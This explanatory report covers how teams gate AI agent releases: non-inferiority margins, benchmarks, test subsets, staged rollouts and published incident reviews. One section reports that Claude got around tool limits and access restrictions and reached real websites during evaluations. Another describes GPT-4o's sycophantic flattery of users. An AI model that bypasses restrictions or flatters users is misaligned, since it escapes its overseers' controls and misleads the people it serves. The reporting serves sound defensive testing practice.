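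Tests that clearly separate safe systems from unsafe ones need far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test provokes harm 90% of the time in an unsafe system and 10% of the time in a safe one. One trial without harm then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that provoke no harm on a benchmark where the corresponding rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. These rates are invented, and a team would have to estimate the rates for its own test.

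The shop should never average rare-harm tests with quality scores. In a suite of 300 tasks, one payment to the wrong customer lowers the average by a third of a percentage point, so two newly passed tasks more than offset it. A rare-harm test with no failures also counts as 100% in the average, although that result may be consistent with three serious errors a day.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* keeps safety out of the average by requiring a 100% pass^k rate, meaning that the agent must pass all three to five attempts at every safety case. Its constructed example has 20 privacy cases with five attempts each. Passing all 100 attempts wouldn't prove that the agent is safe. It would put the failure rate below 3% if every attempt were independent, but only below 14% if repeated attempts at the same case added no information.

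Zero-tolerance rules also sometimes reject a version that is no worse than the current one. If both versions make a serious error once in 1,000 requests, the candidate has a 26% chance of making at least one in 300 trials. The shop should still block a candidate that makes one and investigate, but it should also run the same trials on the current version. If the current version fails too, the shop can't assume that keeping it in service is safe, and may need to limit the refunds the agent can pay without approval.

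### Where public benchmarks belong in the gate

A public benchmark is useful at three points. Before the main tests, the shop can reproduce a published score to check its evaluation harness, much as Spotify uses quality checks to detect faulty experiments. When the shop changes models, public scores can help it choose which ones to test. During the release decision, a drop in the benchmark score can warn of an unexpected regression.

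The constructed shop could use tau-bench's 115 retail tasks as an alarm by running both the current version and the candidate on them. If their results differ on 11% of tasks, the standard error of the change is about 3.1 points, so chance would cause a drop of 7 points or more about 1% of the time. After such a drop, the shop would read the transcripts before releasing anything. The cause might be a general loss of ability or a rule in the shop's own policy that conflicts with tau-bench's. If there is no alarm, the shop has learned little, because this threshold would miss a true drop of 4 points about five times in six.

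Teams can also use a benchmark to check a grader. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) describe a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. They tested two language-model graders on RAGBench, a public set of answers labelled according to whether the source documents support them. They measured the chance that a grader scores a supported answer above an unsupported one, which would be 50% for guessing. The cheaper grader reached only 60%, although all its output was correctly formatted and its explanations were plausible. The stronger one reached 78% overall, but ranged from 62% to 88% depending on the subject. Because of that variation, they also require a fresh set of human-labelled cases from each client, with at least 100 cases for a grader that influences release decisions.

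The shop could go further and require a minimum score on a public benchmark, such as 80% on tau-bench, and there are reasonable arguments for doing so. Outsiders wrote the tasks, so the team cannot quietly make them easier. Customers and regulators can understand the requirement and use it to compare suppliers. The benchmark may also catch a basic weakness that the shop's own suite misses.

The practical objections to a pass mark are stronger. With 115 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 82% would miss an 80% mark about 24% of the time, and one with a true rate of 77% would reach it about 26% of the time. A pass mark also gives the team a reason to tune its agent to tau-bench, even though some of the tasks are faulty or may be in the model's training data, and failing one of them does not harm the shop's customers.

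The mix of tasks in a benchmark can also affect which agent leads. A coding agent may lead because many of the tasks come from the projects it handles best. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examines whether a lead survives when the tasks are reweighted. The paper uses a 2-point margin to avoid overinterpreting small gaps, but only when no rule specific to the release is available. The shop in the constructed example has such a rule and should base its decision on its own tasks. If a contract requires a public score, the shop can report one and set the minimum low enough that only a clearly weak agent would miss it.

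### Margins, repeated attempts and missing results

The shop has to set its margins before it sees the results. Otherwise, a candidate that fails with a 2-point margin may pass because somebody widens the margin to 3 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* bases its margin on the smallest difference that matters in practice, and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.

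For the constructed shop, each point of task success equals about 100 requests a month. At $8 of staff time per failed request, a 2-point margin allows up to $1,600 a month in extra work. The shop could accept that cost for a version with some other clear advantage, but the same reasoning would not justify 2% more refunds to the wrong people.

Small tolerated losses can add up. If five successive versions each lose the full 2 points allowed, an agent that started at 84% ends at 74%, even though every release passed the gate. Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest comparing every release with a fixed earlier version or setting a limit on the total loss. The shop could keep its January release as a second point of comparison for the whole year.

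Repeated attempts at the gate also make it more likely that a worse version passes. A version that is worse by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing one test. If a team tries ten such versions on separate sets of tasks, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. In a simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian with 100 slightly harmful candidates, picking any that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

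The simplest solution is to choose one candidate using development tasks and test it once on tasks the team has set aside. If it fails, the team repairs it and uses new tasks for the next attempt. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* treats individual tasks the same way. Once developers have looked at a set-aside task to fix a fault, it moves to the regular regression suite and a new task replaces it. Nobody may drop a failing task just to get a version released.

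The team also needs a rule for missing results. Suppose 15 of the candidate's 39 failures were attempts that timed out without a result. If the team leaves them out, the success rate rises from 87.0% to 91.6%. The higher rate would be misleading if the timeouts were mostly in long fraud cases, where the agent is most likely to fail.

Zeloni and colleagues use four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. Absent or malformed results can lead to manual review or "not evaluable", but never to promotion. The agent testing framework in *AgentAssay* (2026) similarly has an "inconclusive" verdict alongside pass and fail. An agent that passes 90% of its trials needs about 200 trials to show, by the framework's test, that its true pass rate is at least 85%. With 50 or 100 trials, the verdict is inconclusive.

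A gate can handle missing data well and still approve too many versions that have got worse. Zeloni and colleagues simulated versions whose true pass rate had fallen by 5 points, with a margin of 3 points and 200 test cases. A simple comparison of the two observed rates approved 29.3% of these versions. Their stricter setting still approved 22.2%, because it releases a version unless the estimated probability of a material regression is at least 40%. It mostly checks for evidence of harm rather than requiring evidence that there is none. By the formulas above, a non-inferiority test on the same 200 unpaired cases would approve fewer than 2% of the worse versions, but it would also approve only about 22% of unchanged versions, compared with 76% in their simulation. With 200 unpaired cases, a team can reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. Pairing the cases or adding more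 would reduce both.

With these rules, the constructed shop could write its gate on one page. A missing result counts as a requirement not met.

| Check | Required for release | If not met |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation harness | Reproduces a published benchmark score | Repair it and rerun |
| Severe errors | No wrong payment or skipped identity check in any trial | Reject the version |
| Guardrail metrics | Each shown to be within its margin | Hold and collect more evidence on new tasks |
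| Success metrics | At least one shown to be better | Hold |
| tau-bench retail tasks | No drop of 7 points or more | Read the transcripts before deciding |

This order saves money because the team can skip thousands of guardrail trials if the harness is broken or the agent has already paid the wrong customer.

### Can a subset of tests replace the full suite?

Running every test after every small change is expensive, so teams often run only a subset. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks. It used published results from 12 to 101 agents per benchmark to check how well each subset estimated an agent's full score and how many failures it exposed. None of the methods required running the agent first.

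The best method differed between the two purposes. On SWE-bench Verified, one method sorted tasks by features such as project, length and the presence of an error message, then picked from each category in turn. With 100 of the 500 tasks, its median error was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for random selection, and the typical cost of a run fell from $225 to $47.

Another method used a language model to predict how hard each task would be, then selected the hardest. It exposed a median of 53 failures in 100 tasks, while random selection found about 27. But its estimate of the overall score was off by almost 26 points. A team that wants to find faults should choose hard tasks, but it should not report the pass rate on them as the agent's success rate.

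Sorting by category was sometimes worse than random selection. On a set of programming contests, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2. Small benchmarks were also hard to shorten. With ten of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, random selection was off by 10.8 points and sorting by category by 13.0. Random selection is therefore a sensible default for a team that has not tested a cleverer method on its own suite.

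Even the 1.8-point error is nearly as large as the shop's 2-point margin. Some of that error might cancel out when two versions attempt the same subset, but Asgari and colleagues did not test comparisons between versions. The shop can calculate how much precision it would lose by using a random subset of 60 of its 300 tasks. If the two versions get different results on 11% of the tasks, the standard error is 4.3 points, and a candidate would have to score 5 points higher on the subset to show that it was not 2 points worse.

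*Agentic Behavior Engineering* uses subsets during development and larger sets before release. After each change, developers run 5–15% of the tests, always including every safety case, every case for the rule they changed and every case for a fault they fixed earlier. The constructed shop could do the same with about 45 tasks a day, then run the full suite and the protected tasks when it had a version it wanted to release.

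## What have release gates caught and missed in practice?

Few organisations publish what their release gates have blocked. Results from three gates appeared in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have described releases that passed their checks and then went wrong. Most of these accounts cover a single system and come from the people who built it, so they are good evidence of how gates fail but not of how often they do.

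### Two rejections in 38 runs

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes the release gate for a marketing assistant made up of eight specialised agents. The company was using the assistant internally and had not yet launched it. Each time a developer merged a change, software tested the new build on a set of questions, which grew from 59 to 133 over four weeks. A build had to meet five thresholds.

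| Measure | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Research conversations that kept their context | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of answers beat | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers citing a source when they needed one | At least 80% | 50–100% |

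The gate promoted any build that met all five thresholds, rolled back any build with a measure below 70% of its threshold, and held the rest for human review. It promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. The two rolled-back builds had 100% task success, but only half of their answers that needed a source cited one. A gate that checked only task success and speed would have promoted both.

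Those rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. Maiorano counts the two builds as severe regressions because they failed the gate's own measure, and no separate evidence shows that they would have harmed users. They were also the first two runs, so the study has no earlier build they could have regressed from.

The thresholds were also loose. Before the study, the assistant usually completed 92–95% of tasks, so success could fall by more than ten points without stopping a release. The safety score was exactly 97.0% in 18 of the first 20 runs, perhaps because the same test failed each time without ever delaying a release. At the constructed shop, a 95% safety threshold would let the agent pass even if it paid the wrong person in one of 20 fraud tests. The shop's own gate rejects a version for a single wrong payment and compares its other results with those of the current version, so it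 should detect a fall from 97% to 85%.

The published pseudocode also mishandles response time if copied literally. It treats higher values as better for every measure, so it would roll back any build that answered in under 10.5 seconds.

### Simulated users found different faults

A later study, *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026), added two kinds of test to the single questions. In one, a language model asks natural follow-up questions. In the other, simulated users have a goal, a personality and limited patience, and a second model judges whether they achieved their goal.

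In one scenario, the user asked the agent which option had the highest score and then asked it to apply that option. The agent named the right option but, instead of applying it, only told the user where to find the settings. This kind of failure occurred in 23% of the scenarios that combined a question with an action. The refund agent could fail in the same way by explaining the policy correctly but never issuing the refund, and a test that asked only about the policy would miss this failure. In four of 15 conversations, the agent answered the opening question acceptably but completely lost track of the conversation during the follow-up questions.

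The study covers 257 runs over about three months. The single questions and the main set of simulated users led to very different verdicts.

| Test | Runs | Promote | Hold | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 83 | 54 | 29 | 0 |
| Simulated users | 21 | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Only the single-question tests could block a release automatically. The simulated-user results went to the people who decided whether to release, so the seven "roll back" verdicts don't mean that seven releases were blocked.

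Maiorano also changed the rules between the two studies. In the second, a build could be rolled back only if its pass rate was below 60%. Under that rule, the two builds rejected in the first study would probably have been held instead. Maiorano also raised the limit on response time from 15 to 25 seconds as the set of questions grew, even though the first study had reported that internal users consistently gave up on answers slower than 15 seconds. If a team relaxes a limit as its agent approaches it, the limit no longer provides the protection it was meant to give.

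The single promotion also calls for caution. It came from the last of nine runs on the same day, whose pass rates ranged from 57% to 70%, and the run just before it had led to a rollback decision. The team was fixing the agent during this time, so some of the improvement may be real. But the promoted run only narrowly passed the 70% threshold, with a 95% interval from 60% to 77%, and repeated attempts increase the chance that a version passes by luck.

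The simulator was at fault in 21 of the 224 recorded failures because the simulated user had stepped out of character. An early setting also made 52% of simulated impatient users give up. Maiorano judged that rate unrealistic and corrected the setting. Nobody has yet compared the simulator's failure rates with support tickets or customer satisfaction scores.

### Did the gates reject the right things?

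To check the first gate's verdicts, Maiorano had two people judge 60 answers. The gate had passed 40 of them and failed 20. The two people agreed with each other on 83% of the answers, but they agreed with the gate on only 67% and 63%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.36 between the two people, and 0.17 and 0.00 between each of them and the gate.

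Much of this disagreement is harmless, because the gate had failed 16 of the 20 answers for being slow, which nobody could tell from reading the text. It is more worrying that a language-model judge rejected nine of the 40 answers the gate had passed, for problems such as cut-off text, invented product features and replies in the wrong language. The gate's automatic checks could measure speed and find citations but often missed bad content, so a team needs graders for both.

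Of the three gates, only Protom's AGO has published error rates, and they come from a simulation. Protom is a consulting firm that uses AGO to assess clients' systems. The clients' data is confidential, so the study by Zeloni and colleagues, who work at Protom, doesn't report how many releases AGO blocked or how those decisions turned out. The simulation shows how often AGO's stricter setting would promote a version whose true pass rate had changed by five points or stayed the same.

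| Test cases | 5 points worse | Unchanged | 5 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.0% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 34.5% | 60.7% | 85.1% |
| 200 | 22.2% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

With 20 cases, a promotion is weak evidence, because the gate promotes a third of worse versions and only half of unchanged ones. AGO's less strict setting promoted 29.8–43.9% of worse versions, which at some sample sizes was no better than comparing the two pass rates.

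AGO marks cases it cannot evaluate as "not evaluable" so that missing results don't count as passes. One such case sends the whole run to manual review, and if every case is "not evaluable", the run is too. Zeloni and colleagues also tie approval of a language-model grader to its exact version and instructions, so a client that switches to a newer grader has to validate it again. An audit during their own study showed the need for such checks when it caught a bug that had silently limited how many documents the grader received.

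### A release that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had been through an extensive gate. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline tests generally looked good and that users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. However, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI followed the measurements over the testers' concerns and released the update.

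None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's written rules for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had tested each change in the update separately and found it beneficial, but its early assessment was that the changes together may have caused the sycophancy.

The A/B test had a subtler weakness, which was that it partly measured something the model had learned to get. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and the test counted the same kind of rating. If the constructed shop trained its agent on customer ratings and then used ratings to approve it, an agent that granted every refund would probably do very well.

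OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

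It's easier to see in hindsight that the testers were right. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, so outsiders can't tell how many good releases a veto would delay. At the shop, the team could put a candidate on hold when a tester has a doubt, and write tasks to check that doubt. If a tester feels that the agent gives in too easily, for example, the tasks could include customers who insist on refunds they aren't owed.

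### Faults too small or too rare for the tests

Some faults arise outside model releases. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the company's serving systems that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes dropped the most likely next word from consideration.

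Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, then releases them to small groups first, but none of this caught the faults. The tests were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so an attempt could include one and still pass. The routing fault initially affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if every affected request had failed, the pass rate would have fallen by 0.8 points, less than half the standard error of the constructed shop's 300-task suite.

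A routine change to how traffic was distributed then made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of that model's requests. Around 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a few users had a much worse experience than average. Anthropic saw complaints rise but could not clearly connect them to a particular change, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations.

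It responded by adding tests designed to distinguish a working system from a broken one, including a check for unexpected characters, and decided to run quality tests continuously on the live systems. The example shop could similarly use a test account to send a few known refund requests through its live service each hour. The shop should also break down its complaint figures by server and type of request, because a serious fault in one group may not show up in the total.

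Claude Code got worse again in 2026, this time because of three separate product changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how each change passed the release gates.

In March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, the change gave slightly worse results and much faster answers for most tasks. Anthropic accepted that trade-off, but users disliked it, and the company reversed the change after about a month. The tests had measured the loss in quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much loss users would accept, which is the same judgement needed to set a non-inferiority margin.

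Another change was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent lost its record of why it was doing things. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and internal use. A test suite can't trigger this bug unless it leaves a session idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal to the company, also made the bug harder to reproduce.

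In April, Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing found no regression. Engineers later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop on one of many tests could be due to chance, but the same drop appeared with two different models, which makes that less likely.

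Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions. It also promised gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might reduce the model's ability, and wants more of its staff to use the same build as the public. The shop's gate should also cover changes to the agent's instructions, tools and settings, since any of them can change its behaviour as much as a new model.

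### Tests that reached real websites

An evaluation can also cause harm before release. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

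Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes part of the response. The company built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent test transcripts and found several badly configured environments that models had made use of, but none of these had led to outside systems being compromised.

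Then in October came Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in its web tool.

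Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations.

An agent with working tools can do real damage in a test, so its environment needs protection that does not depend on the agent behaving well, as the link-shortening cases illustrate. A limit built into one tool may have gaps, so the network should block every outside address by default, whatever tool the agent uses. The shop should run its 300 tasks with invented customers, a simulated payment system and no passwords or keys that work on the live service. Before each run, it should try to reach an outside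 address and an actual payment account from inside the environment, and confirm that both attempts fail.

Isolation makes tests less realistic, and differences between simulated and live tools caused most of OpenAI's largest forecasting errors. Saved copies of web pages can restore some realism. The shop can also simulate its payment provider's errors and delays. Whatever it can't reproduce safely has to wait for a closely supervised trial with real customers.

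### When a threshold cannot settle the decision

Developers of the most capable models have further gates for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds and link them to safeguards, but tests often can't show whether a model has crossed one. In that case, a developer can still release the model with stricter protections as a precaution. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold that required them.

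Such decisions draw on evidence well beyond scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that release covers safety tests required by the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a detailed assessment of whether the models had harmful aims or habits. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* considers whether its models might take autonomous actions that contribute to a catastrophe. It argues from several kinds of evidence, rather than from a passing score, that the risk is not significant. As of October 2026, Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months under the policy.

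OpenAI's 2025 account describes a similar mixture. Tests for severe risks and misuse could block a release, while OpenAI mostly used tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. After releasing a sycophantic model, OpenAI let tests for more of these behaviours block a release and gave human judgement more weight in the decision.

Experts can consider evidence that nobody anticipated when setting the thresholds, but their judgement is harder for outsiders to check, particularly when the company making the argument wants to release the model. The shop can reduce this problem by having someone outside the development team write down the case for and against each release. If its fraud tests are inconclusive, it could also follow Anthropic's precaution on a smaller scale by releasing the agent with a $20 refund limit and sending larger refunds to staff.

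### How many companies rely on tests alone?

Surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat suggest that many companies let automated tests decide what to release, though support for this may have fallen. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents from organisations that deploy autonomous agents said they already released some changes on automated results alone or were building systems to do so within a year, down from 75% in July.

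The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations with such agents, so the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points even if the sample were random. Both surveys instead used volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and different people answered each time. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group, but this change doesn't explain the drop in the overall share, because the share among decision-makers also fell, from 88% to 61%.

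Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* reports that 66% of the June survey's 157 respondents allowed or were planning such releases. That figure seems to include organisations without autonomous agents, and the August figure on the same basis would be 47%. The figures from the three surveys therefore aren't directly comparable, and three surveys are too few to show a lasting change.

In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release said that an AI feature had passed those tests and then failed a customer within the past year. This figure doesn't measure how often releases fail, because a company with 100 releases has many more chances to report one failure than a company with two. Machine Learning Times reports that the most common complaint about automated evaluations in the June survey was that they did not match real-world outcomes.

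### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, then expands if live measures stay within set limits. This reduces the harm from faults the tests missed. The shop could plan its candidate's release as follows.

| Stage | What the candidate does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Proposes replies and refunds for 300 requests, which staff check | It proposes no wrong payment |
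| Small release | Handles one request in five for about a week (500 requests), with a low refund limit | It makes no wrong payment, and staff correct fewer than 30 refunds |
| Half of traffic | Handles half of all requests for a month (5,000 requests) | Its correction rate is no worse than the current version's by more than the agreed margin |

Staff currently correct refunds in 4% of requests, so the shop would expect about 20 corrections among the 500. The candidate fails the stage if it reaches 30. It has only about a 2% chance of failing if it is no worse than the current rate, about an 18% chance if its true rate is 5%, and a 96% chance if its true rate is 8%. The small release can therefore catch a large decline but will usually miss a modest one.

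The small release will usually miss rare mistakes too, but it limits the damage they can do. The shop also has to wait before counting mistakes, because a customer may take days to notice a missing refund.

The team should choose the conditions for a rollback in advance and give someone on every shift, including weekends, the authority to start one. OpenAI's sycophancy problem, for example, became clear on a Sunday. A single wrong payment should stop the candidate automatically, while a rise in complaints might first trigger a review of transcripts. A rollback can't recover money that has already gone out, so the shop could delay the agent's payments by an hour during the early stages.

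Going back to an old version can be difficult. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of additional engineering, and only 13% found it almost as easy as changing a setting. After that much rework, putting the old model back into the new software may not restore the old behaviour. The shop should save the model version, instructions, tools and settings together, and practise restoring all of them before it releases the candidate.

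### Returning failures to the suite

A failure that gets past the gate can become a new test. Maiorano's system automatically adds failed and low-confidence cases to its regression questions, then reruns the full evaluation after a fix. OpenAI's sycophancy tests and Anthropic's check for stray characters also came from failures in live use.

Suppose the shop's agent pays a customer twice because the payment system timed out. The team should reproduce the timeout in the test environment and confirm that the faulty version fails the new task. If it passes, the task does not reproduce the problem. The team should then check that the repaired version passes, and add variations with different amounts and longer delays to test whether the fix works beyond the original case.

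The shop should also check whether the improved gate would have stopped the release. Anthropic did this with its automated code reviewer after the Claude Code faults. Given the code it needed for context, the reviewer found the bug running on Opus 4.7 but missed it on Opus 4.6. The shop can keep a few of its faulty versions and run them through the gate whenever it changes a task, grader or threshold.

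Adding failed cases to a test suite makes it harder, so the pass rate may fall even when the agent has not changed. In Maiorano's study, task success declined as the question set grew, and the study could not fully separate the effect of harder questions from that of a worse assistant. The shop should rerun the current version on the expanded suite before comparing it with the next candidate, as it should after changing the grader.
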